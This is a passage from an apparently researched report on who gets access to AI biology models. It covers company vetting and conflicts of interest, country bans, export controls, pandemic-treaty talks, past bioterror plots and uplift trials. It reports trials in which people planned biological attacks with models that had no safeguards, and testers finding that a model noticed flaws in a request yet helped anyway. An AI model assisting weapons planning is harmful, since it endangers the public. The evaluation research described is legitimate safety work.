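A scientist who applies to an AI company for access may be applying to a competitor. Google's parent company already owned a drug developer, Isomorphic, when Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3. Anthropic has since bought a company that was building AI to plan drug research, as Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. In June 2026 Anthropic announced its own drug programmes, for diseases that the industry considers unprofitable. It said the experience would help it build better tools for everyone else, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*.

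Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments near San Francisco, which its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed in a Reuters interview. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that a spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery but would not elaborate.

In July 2026 Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, a company whose only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the sale, describes two programmes for rare inherited muscle diseases. In both diseases, muscle cells lose their connection to the tissue around them. Mithril designed an antibody that binds the cells to that tissue. In the first mouse experiment, the animals on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated ones. Four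 of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one on the highest dose. The experiment was small, but the company had gone from an idea to a promising animal result in less than 18 months.

Mithril shows how much one person can do with a general-purpose model, but Tranbarger had help that most independent scientists lack. The investment firm Atlas Venture provided money, part-time advisers provided expertise, and 11 outside laboratories did the experiments. Claude kept track of contracts and schedules, organised data, drafted emails and helped plan the experiments. A biology filter would let most of the office work through. Mithril's success therefore suggests that a small laboratory can gain a lot from AI even without the answers a filter would block, as long as it can pay others to run its experiments.

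*Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's own programmes and its partnerships with six organisations, from the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb to smaller biotechnology firms. Anthropic says the work has taught it how Claude can support drug development and where Claude needs to improve. This is plausible, since a company that has never run a drug programme would struggle to know what one needs. Tranbarger now works at Anthropic, according to 龙, and human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

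Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it decides which outsiders may ask Mythos about drug development and also stores what they ask. Ya Libnan cites two people familiar with the company who said it faces a trust problem, because customers may worry that it will learn from their competing work. Start-ups usually have to accept the standard contract, whereas a large drug company can negotiate special terms or use another supplier.

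Anthropic's choice of unprofitable diseases makes this more awkward for small laboratories. Large firms mostly avoid these diseases, so the people already working on them are often academics, charities and tiny companies like Mithril, and they are the most likely to find that their supplier has become a rival. But another well-funded drug programme is good news for children with these diseases, and Anthropic may take on work that nobody else would have paid for.

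There is no public evidence that Anthropic has refused a competitor for commercial reasons or used a customer's questions in its own drug research. But an applicant who is refused without explanation can't rule out a commercial motive. Anthropic could reduce the grounds for suspicion by denying its drug developers access to applications and stored questions, giving reasons for refusals, and having someone outside the company hear appeals. Outside reviewers would cost money and need to understand biosecurity, but using them wouldn't require loosening any safeguards.

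## Which countries gain and lose access

The retired biochemist's options would also depend on the country they worked in. AI companies and the US government exclude China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries by name, mostly because they consider those countries rivals or threats. Almost no rules exclude the poorest countries by name, but scientists there face prices, paperwork and delivery times that scientists in rich countries barely notice.

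### Regional bars

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* lists the places where people may use its models through its programming interface. OpenAI may suspend accounts used outside the listed places. In May 2026 the list left out China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela, which together have about 1.75 billion people, a little over a fifth of humanity. It included nearly all low-income countries, among them Sierra Leone, Uganda and Yemen.

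Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its bar to any organisation, wherever it operates, that companies from excluded regions own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A diagnostics firm in Singapore loses access if its majority owner is a Chinese company but keeps it if that owner is Japanese.

Anthropic bars these companies because, it says, Chinese law can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also fears that they could build military applications or use Claude's answers to train rival models. These concerns are more about national power than epidemics, but the bar applies equally to vaccine designers and military contractors.

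Anthropic's August 2026 rules for free research credits exclude legal residents of Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia, Sudan, Syria and several occupied regions of Ukraine. An epidemiologist in Khartoum can buy access from OpenAI but can't apply for Anthropic's credits, while a Sudanese colleague who legally resides in Kenya can apply for them. The two companies' lists differ enough to suggest that the companies don't follow a common assessment of which countries pose a biological risk.

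Specialised biology models have reached Americans first. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), only business customers in the United States could apply for the model when it came out in April 2026, and eligible organisations elsewhere had to wait nearly five months. A smaller gap has since opened among universities. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories, which may get the model free. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, this plan is only for laboratories at US universities, and everyone else, including universities in other countries, needs a business agreement as well as approval.

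Approval has two grades. The lower grade, Discovery, gives an organisation an older model under stricter monitoring, for everyday work such as reading literature and analysing data. The higher grade, Research, includes the newest Rosalind model and requires a further review.

### Chips, laboratory machines and data

Since October 2022 the US government has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese military development. It has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell the H200, a strong chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

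A much broader rule from January 2025 would have exempted 18 allies and capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries, including EU members such as Poland and Portugal, could buy. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips would not have counted towards the cap, so it would have affected few biology laboratories. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

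For most poor countries, money and electricity are bigger obstacles than chip controls. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States held about 75% of the performance of the large AI clusters they could identify, China about 15%, and all other countries the remaining 10%. The exact shares are uncertain because they found only 10–20% of the world's total. A laboratory can rent computers abroad, but the $10,000 that Anthropic allowed Claude for each protein target is more than ten times Sierra Leone's yearly economic output per person.

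Free software doesn't remove the gap in access between countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, which leaves more than a hundred countries with none. Of the 57 leading tools examined closely in the same analysis, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Scientists in the other countries can download many of these tools, but they still need the computing power to run them. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or low-cost computing to developers who host their tools under managed access. This would especially help laboratories with an unreliable power supply.

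In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced licence requirements for certain advanced flow cytometers, which measure cells one at a time, and for some mass spectrometers, which can identify proteins. One of its concerns was that these machines produce the large, detailed datasets that developers need to train biological AI tools. Immunologists also use these machines to study vaccines.

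Governments also limit who can see biological data. In April 2025 the NIH stopped institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access databases. A Justice Department rule that took effect the same month bars American organisations from sending those countries the genomes of more than 100 Americans. China requires foreign organisations to have a Chinese partner and official permission to work with Chinese genetic samples. All these rules concern data about people, and governments justify them on grounds of privacy and national security. Most pathogen sequences and the AlphaFold database remain open worldwide, so the rules hinder a laboratory that studies inherited disease much more than one that tracks outbreaks.

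### Two promises in one treaty

Countries were arguing over such controls long before AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Members promise in Article III not to help anyone acquire them. Under Article X, they promise "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes and agree to apply the treaty without hampering each other's development.

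The two promises conflict because the goods are dual-use. A fermenter, a heated tank for growing microbes, can produce a vaccine or a weapon. A state helps a weapons programme if it sells one to a dishonest buyer, and breaks its promise of exchange if it refuses an honest one. Each exporter has to judge its buyers for itself because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, whereas nuclear exporters can draw on reports from international inspectors. Talks on creating an inspection system for the convention collapsed in 2001, after the United States rejected the draft.

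Forty-two countries and the European Union coordinate those judgements through the Australia Group. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and investigators found that Iraq had bought some of the ingredients from foreign companies through ordinary trade. The members later added pathogens, toxins and biological equipment to their common lists. Exporting a listed item requires a licence, but each government decides for itself whether to grant one. If one member has refused a sale, another is supposed to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, so that the buyer can't get around the refusal by going to another country.

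Members defend the controls as the practical way to carry out Article III. They point out that a licence is a check and not a ban, that they refuse few applications, and that companies sell sensitive equipment more willingly when somebody has checked the buyer.

Many states in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, call the arrangement discriminatory. A self-selected and mostly wealthy group decides what they may buy, although they accepted the same treaty ban, and its members often trade with each other under lighter rules. The critics want all parties to the treaty to negotiate the controls together, and they want a way to challenge refusals. A low refusal rate doesn't fully answer them, because it leaves out buyers who expected so much trouble that they never applied. The wealthier group's members share their refusals confidentially, so outsiders can't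 test either side's account.

India criticised export-control groups of this kind for many years before joining the Australia Group in 2018. Its membership counts against the claim that the group is closed to developing countries, but it also gives the remaining critics some support, since India found joining more useful than waiting for a fairer system. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider, among other subjects, a permanent mechanism for cooperation under Article X. If the mechanism helped countries buy equipment and train staff, it would address the loss that the critics complain about while leaving export licences in place.

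### Samples in return for vaccines

Poorer countries control early samples of new pathogens, which richer countries need. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus with the World Health Organization. It objected that foreign companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The dispute led to a 2011 arrangement for pandemic influenza, under which manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines, medicines or other help.

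The WHO Pandemic Agreement would extend this bargain to other pathogens. Member states adopted the agreement as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but left out its most disputed part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences and in return get a fair share of the products made with them. The main text asks participating companies to aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Countries can't ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex.

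The main dispute is over how firmly to link the two sides. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that several developing-country groups want standard, legally binding contracts with manufacturers. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has called them a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for its group, replied that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has promised.

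The African countries go further and propose what they call a federated model (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The country or a regional centre would always keep the samples and data. A manufacturer would need a data agreement with that centre and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before it could use them. One objection is that companies can often find a sequence elsewhere. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence does not give a company lawful, traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they get in return.

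A company that signed a standing contract before an outbreak could open the data on the first day, while one that had to start negotiating then would lose weeks as the virus spread. The federated model also seems hard to reconcile with a release like Zhang Yongzhen's, since anyone can download data from an open website without signing an agreement. The model's supporters would need to say whether a scientist could still publish a sequence in an emergency.

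Negotiators also disagree about which pathogens the system should cover and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. They had not finished by November 2026. They now aim to present the annex to the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing meeting, in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even then, the bargain will have a large gap because the United States, home to several major vaccine makers, has left the WHO.

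### An outbreak in Sierra Leone

Suppose a public laboratory in Sierra Leone receives samples from a cluster of patients with an unexplained fever, and its standard tests are negative. The staff want to sequence the virus, use an AI model to help interpret the result, and order synthetic DNA for a new diagnostic test.

Sequencing no longer requires a large institute. In 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, scientists flew portable sequencers to Guinea in their luggage and got results within a day of receiving a sample. But the machines use chemicals that expire and often have to stay cold. A laboratory that runs out may wait two weeks for a delivery to arrive and clear customs. It could send samples to a foreign laboratory instead, but the courier needs permits for infectious material, and the health ministry may hesitate to let the samples leave because it has no promise of getting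 a vaccine in return.

The laboratory can use ordinary AI models because Sierra Leone is on OpenAI's list. Anthropic's Fable would pass many of the laboratory's virology questions to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Identity verification* rules out employee badges, digital documents and temporary paper IDs, so a scientist who has only a temporary ID could be locked out if Anthropic asked for proof of identity. The best route to GPT-Rosalind may be OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers public health teams free use of the model if OpenAI accepts their application. An American university with approval couldn't lend the laboratory its login, because OpenAI limits approved access to an organisation's own authorised staff and internal work. The university would have to ask OpenAI whether it could run the analysis for the laboratory.

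Losing the best model shouldn't delay the first identification of a virus by much. Free software can compare a new sequence with known viruses, and OpenAI's Rosalind Workbench, which includes tools for checking sequencing data, doesn't require access to the restricted model. The loss matters more afterwards, when the laboratory may get worse answers about how the virus differs from its relatives or which existing drug might work against it.

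Synthetic DNA could take longer. The laboratory wants a harmless fragment of the virus as a control, to show that its new test works. Synthesis screening may flag the order because the fragment matches a dangerous virus. The supplier then has to find out who the customer is, and it may never have sold to this laboratory before. If the virus is on the Australia Group's list, the shipment may also need an export licence. If a known contact at the WHO could vouch for the laboratory the same day, the supplier could keep the check and avoid most of this delay.

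Other countries bear some of the cost of waiting. Say that 100 people are infected when the laboratory first becomes suspicious, that the number doubles every five days, and that one infected person in 1,000 travels abroad while infectious. The chance that at least one of the first 100 takes the virus abroad is about 10%. After *t* days of delay, the number of infections is

100 × 2^(*t*/5)

Waiting two weeks for chemicals and one week for DNA makes *t* = 21. By then about 1,800 people have been infected, and the chance that the virus has spread abroad is about 84%. If a regional store could supply the chemicals immediately, the delay would fall to a week, infections to about 260 and the chance of spread abroad to about 23%. These numbers are invented, and a real delay would probably do less harm because doctors can isolate patients before they identify the virus. In this example, poverty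 and distance cause the first two weeks of the delay, and security rules cause only the last week.

The government may also delay the announcement. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A health minister who remembers this knows that reporting early can lead to travel bans, and without the annex, the minister can't point to any guaranteed benefit from doing so.

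### Why some states stay excluded

Supporters of controls reply that some states that ask for free exchange have run weapons programmes, or still do. The Soviet Union secretly built an enormous programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention. The US State Department has concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, which both governments deny. An exporter can't take back a fermenter or a specialist's training if the buyer turns out to have lied.

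AI could make a capable state more dangerous even if it seems to add little. Chan and colleagues expect AI to help states less than other users, relative to their existing capabilities. But they point out that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when a state combines it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories.

This is a good argument for controlling equipment, expert training and downloadable model weights, but a weaker one for controlling hosted models, because a company can withdraw them. A regional ban is also a blunt way to stop a weapons programme, because it excludes every hospital and university in the country. Zhang's team, which released the coronavirus genome, worked in Shanghai, where using Claude or GPT today would break the companies' rules. Some scientists in excluded countries break these rules, and others can use Chinese open-weight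 models instead.

A company could instead verify individual laboratories in those countries, as it does elsewhere. Anthropic objects that an honest laboratory can't refuse if its government demands the login or the results. If that is right, checking the laboratory's staff and projects won't prevent misuse by the government, and the company can only limit what the model will tell anyone there. The company could still let the model answer questions about identifying an outbreak, because such answers help other countries too and add little to a weapons programme that already employs virologists.

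The argument for restricting access barely applies to Sierra Leone, which nobody accuses of developing biological weapons. Its laboratories could get affordable chemicals, computing time and a quick way to show that an order is legitimate without any state relaxing its controls on Russia or North Korea.

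## How much danger comes from individuals and small groups

The case for access rules depends on the few people who might cause an epidemic and on how much AI would help them. Cults and terrorists have tried to use biological weapons since at least the 1980s, mostly without success. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether AI models would improve an attacker's chances.

### Aum Shinrikyo

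Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme known outside a state. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long predicted an apocalypse, and he decided to bring it about after a humiliating election defeat in 1990.

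His followers first tried to make botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison. The liquid they produced had no effect on mice, but they sprayed it from trucks around Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, not even a member who had reportedly slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of their Tokyo headquarters. Neighbours complained about the smell, and officials collected a sample but did not test it for microbes. *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reports that tests years later identified a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is generally harmless to healthy people. Doctors at 39 medical facilities serving the area told the researchers that they had seen no cases of anthrax.

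Aum had money, premises and educated staff, but its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone. The head of the programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row. At the report's launch, Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that a trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, but that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's history fits this, since it made the nerve agent sarin and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

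Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because of its own mistakes as because biological weapons are hard to make, so a more careful group might do better. But the cult faced several obstacles in a row, and if it had overcome the first, the next would probably have stopped it.

### A short record

Other groups have had little more success with biological weapons. In 1984 followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated food in Oregon with salmonella, intending only to make people ill for a short time. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that the attack infected 751 people and put 45 in hospital but killed nobody. Al-Qaida allegedly sought anthrax bacteria in the 1990s, and American officials said in late 2001 that its efforts to make a weapon had failed, according to *Anthrax revisited*. The anthrax letters of 2001 did kill people, but investigators blamed a scientist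 at a government laboratory.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) cites a database of 89 biological plots in which people apparently intended to release an agent. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The plotters used an agent in 23 of these. Four plots caused ten or more casualties, and none caused as many as 100. The database starts in 1990, so it leaves out the 1984 Oregon poisonings.

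Eighty-nine plots are too few to rule out a serious danger. If each plot independently had a 1-in-30 chance of causing 100 casualties, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such attack in 89 plots (0.967^89 ≈ 0.05), so the record doesn't quite rule out a risk that high. Few of the plots were also serious programmes. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, Aum's and the 2001 letters.

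The record also contains little evidence about epidemics. Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person, so Aum could not have started an epidemic with them even if its weapons had worked. Supporters of restriction mainly fear contagious agents, which hardly anyone is known to have tried to use.

Past failures may also have kept the number of attempts down. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, and Aum turned to chemical weapons. If AI made biological weapons easier to produce, other groups might decide they were worth pursuing. Aum kept trying for years after its first failure, and a group that persistent could make use of better advice.

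### The safety record of community laboratories

Independent scientists have a good safety record. No outbreak or biological attack is publicly known to have begun in a community laboratory. Genspace, one of the first of these laboratories, opened in Brooklyn in 2010. Most community laboratories work only with organisms that do not make healthy people ill. In a survey of do-it-yourself biologists published in 2013 by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, only 8% worked exclusively at home. The rest had other people around them at least some of the time.

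The known problems are small. In 2017 Bavarian officials found potentially harmful bacteria in gene-editing kits that an American company sold to hobbyists, and the EU's disease control agency judged the risk to users low. A few biohackers have injected themselves with untested gene therapies, but the risk is mainly to themselves.

Nobody collects accident reports from all community laboratories, so minor infections could go unnoticed. Fifteen years of work by a fairly small number of groups is also too short a record to reveal the risk of a very rare disaster. The best reason for confidence is that members work with organisms such as baker's yeast, which cannot start an epidemic. There would be less reason for confidence if AI encouraged some of them to work with dangerous viruses.

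### Trials of written and computer-based work

In most uplift trials, researchers give two groups of people the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can use AI models as well.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The participants worked on eight sets of in silico (computer-based) problems relevant to biosecurity, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those in the AI group could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high.

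Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed. On one test of practical virology, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models as well as they could have.

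The exception among the eight sets was a long virology task for which the researchers gave both groups the scientific paper containing the key information. The group with models did no better than the other, scoring 53% against 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which models do well. Nearly 90% of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them.

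Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials that tested planning an attack rather than answering questions. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained fewer critical errors. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to Gupta and colleagues' table of earlier trials.

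Gupta and colleagues, most of whom did the work for Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial and found no material uplift in biology. The 139 participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. Some used an unreleased AI model and others used an ordinary search engine, and experts scored the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. The standard for material uplift was high. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. The same model met this standard for radiological weapons, so the test could detect uplift.

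The two companies tested different models and set different tasks, which may be enough to explain the different results. Results also depend on what a model is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, instead of with the internet. This is a sensible way to measure what one more release would add, but it could show almost no uplift even if both models helped a beginner a great deal. The trial was small and included no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

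### Trials in a laboratory

The largest published laboratory trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. They received no instruction apart from safety training and a short course on using AI.

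Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which DNA fragments and chemicals to use. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because movements are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The models still seem to have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore slightly reduce the chance of success or more than double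 it.

So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a moderate one.

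Five people with hardly any experience and no AI also completed the central tasks within eight weeks, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill is not an absolute barrier. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from a 2024 pilot with eight participants. It saw no sign of uplift from AI, but everyone, including those who had only the internet, did surprisingly well at basic laboratory procedures. In the larger trial, however, the organisers provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants did each task separately. An attacker would have to arrange all of this alone and in secret.

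### Plans, skill and materials

An attacker needs a workable plan, the skill to carry it out, and the right materials and equipment. AI models help most with the plan. They help less with skill, since someone may know what a healthy cell culture should look like and still fail to grow one. A model can also suggest what materials to buy, but suppliers can still refuse to sell them.

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological AI tools could help design simple things such as toxins but not yet a new virus. They stressed that anyone with a design would still have to produce it in a laboratory. The conclusion about viruses is partly out of date, because scientists have since used AI to design working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. A laboratory is still necessary, although Anthropic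 points out that cheaper DNA, standard kits and common machines have made materials easier to get.

It is tempting to conclude that better plans do not matter as long as the other obstacles remain. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of making a good plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out and a 10% chance of getting the materials. The chance of managing all three is

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. If a model raises the first figure to 30%, the total rises to one in about 670. The danger from this person is still small, but it has tripled.

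This invented example assumes the three chances are independent, and they probably aren't. People who are good in a laboratory can usually plan an experiment too. If everyone with the necessary skill could already make the plan, better planning advice would add nothing. People with a single gap may gain most, such as a trained biologist who needs knowledge from another field. Chan and colleagues also suggest that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. A trial that recruits only novices would not measure the benefit to people with training.

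### Is the evidence still thin?

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 paper by researchers from the AI companies Cohere and Mistral, Stanford University and other institutions, reviewed studies of whether AI increases biological risk. The researchers found that the studies were at an early stage and often speculative, with weak or poorly explained methods. They concluded that the models of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

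The critics described the early trials reasonably well. One of the first was a classroom exercise in 2023 that had no comparison group, according to Gupta and colleagues. The research organisation RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most mild uplift. The trials published in 2026 are larger and better designed, and Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit for computer-based work. The critics' caution about physical work has held up better so far.

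Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5 is more worrying, but outsiders have less evidence to judge it by. In August 2026 Anthropic defined the "significant uplift" it had found as capabilities a malicious actor could not get anywhere else. It did not limit this to novices, and its examples of dangerous actors included states. Two months earlier, Anthropic had been less certain about people with only a basic technical background. It wrote in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on their capabilities and risks, that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model could significantly help such people make a known weapon. It applied the safeguards as if the model could.

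In one trial described in that system card, five teams of three planned a catastrophic biological attack using a version of the model without safeguards. The teams rated the model's help as moderate to high for most steps, but lower for obtaining materials and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls these teams non-expert, but each included a biologist with a doctorate, a specialist in operations and an experienced user of AI. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what a disturbed loner could do. Outside testers also found that the model often identified scientific flaws in a request but went ahead anyway, so it might not have prevented Aum's mistakes.

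Another exercise produced stronger evidence, though its participants were trained biologists. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an AI expert and asked the teams to work out how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. With only six teams, the ranking could easily be luck. But if a model can stand in for a specialist, it would help a small laboratory that cannot afford one as much as it would help an attacker.

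In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judged that the next version, Mythos 5.1, could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a known weapon. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cannot refute this, because it used models about a year older than Fable 5. A written exercise also cannot show that a novice would succeed in the laboratory. The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial with current models, more participants and a second group with some biological training. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

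Until someone publishes such results, the case for restricting access is strongest for people with partial training and several kinds of help. The danger from a novice working alone is probably lower, but nobody has measured it with the best models of 2026.

### Independent scientists and malicious novices

People on both sides of this debate use evidence about one group to make claims about another. The good record of community laboratories shows that honest amateurs are careful, but not that open access is safe, because an attacker has no reason to join a shared laboratory or follow its rules. Uplift trials estimate what a beginner with bad intentions might achieve, not whether scientists without an employer are dangerous.

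The retired biochemist from the earlier example fits neither group. After decades of practice, the biochemist could do much more good or harm with a model than the undergraduates in the laboratory trial. So could the university virologist, who also has better equipment. Either could also publish something dangerous by mistake, a risk described by the unilateralist's curse. People's capabilities depend on their skill and materials, and the lack of an affiliation is little evidence of their intentions.

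Investigators have harmed innocent people by wrongly suspecting them of bioterrorism. In 2004 the American artist Steve Kurtz called the emergency services when his wife died of heart failure. The police noticed laboratory equipment that he used for his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. His bacteria were harmless, but prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had obtained them. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

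Lack of an affiliation would be a useful warning sign only if it were more common among attackers than among honest people with the same skills. There are too few known attackers to establish whether it is, but Aum had offices, scientifically trained staff and front companies through which it bought chemicals. One of those companies might have passed a check that required only an organisation and a plausible purpose, while the biochemist might have failed it.

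## How much danger comes from states and large institutions

Governments, universities and drug companies would keep their access under almost any vetting scheme. They also have a much longer record with dangerous pathogens than cults or terrorists do. During the Second World War the Japanese army killed thousands of people in China with plague and other diseases. Since the 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, accidents have caused most of the known deaths from pathogens held by institutions.

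### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ran its secret weapons programme while it was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network that the government set up in 1974 and presented as civilian. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes and factories, some of which could make either medicines or weapons. Its scientists' work included altering bacteria to resist antibiotics.

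Western governments did not grasp Biopreparat's size until 1989, when the Soviet biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described a programme ten times as large as they had suspected. Biopreparat had kept its purpose mostly hidden for 15 years despite having tens of thousands of staff, partly because most of its researchers did not know the purpose either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, described scientists who learned it only after being promoted into an inner circle. Most of the others assumed they were doing basic or defensive research. If an AI company had asked them about their intentions, they would have sincerely given reassuring answers.

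In April 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, give the official toll of 66 deaths from 96 cases and witnesses' estimate of about 105 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* counts 68 deaths from 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and suggests the plant may have released as little as several milligrams of spores. The true number of deaths remains unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most hospital records.

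Workers had complained about clogged filters and airborne spores. After the accident, officials blamed contaminated meat, sent families false death reports and kept independent scientists out. President Boris Yeltsin admitted what had happened 13 years later. Anthrax is not contagious, so the outbreak ended within weeks. The Soviet Union also grew smallpox as a weapon, and a similar accident with it could have started an epidemic.

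### The anthrax letters

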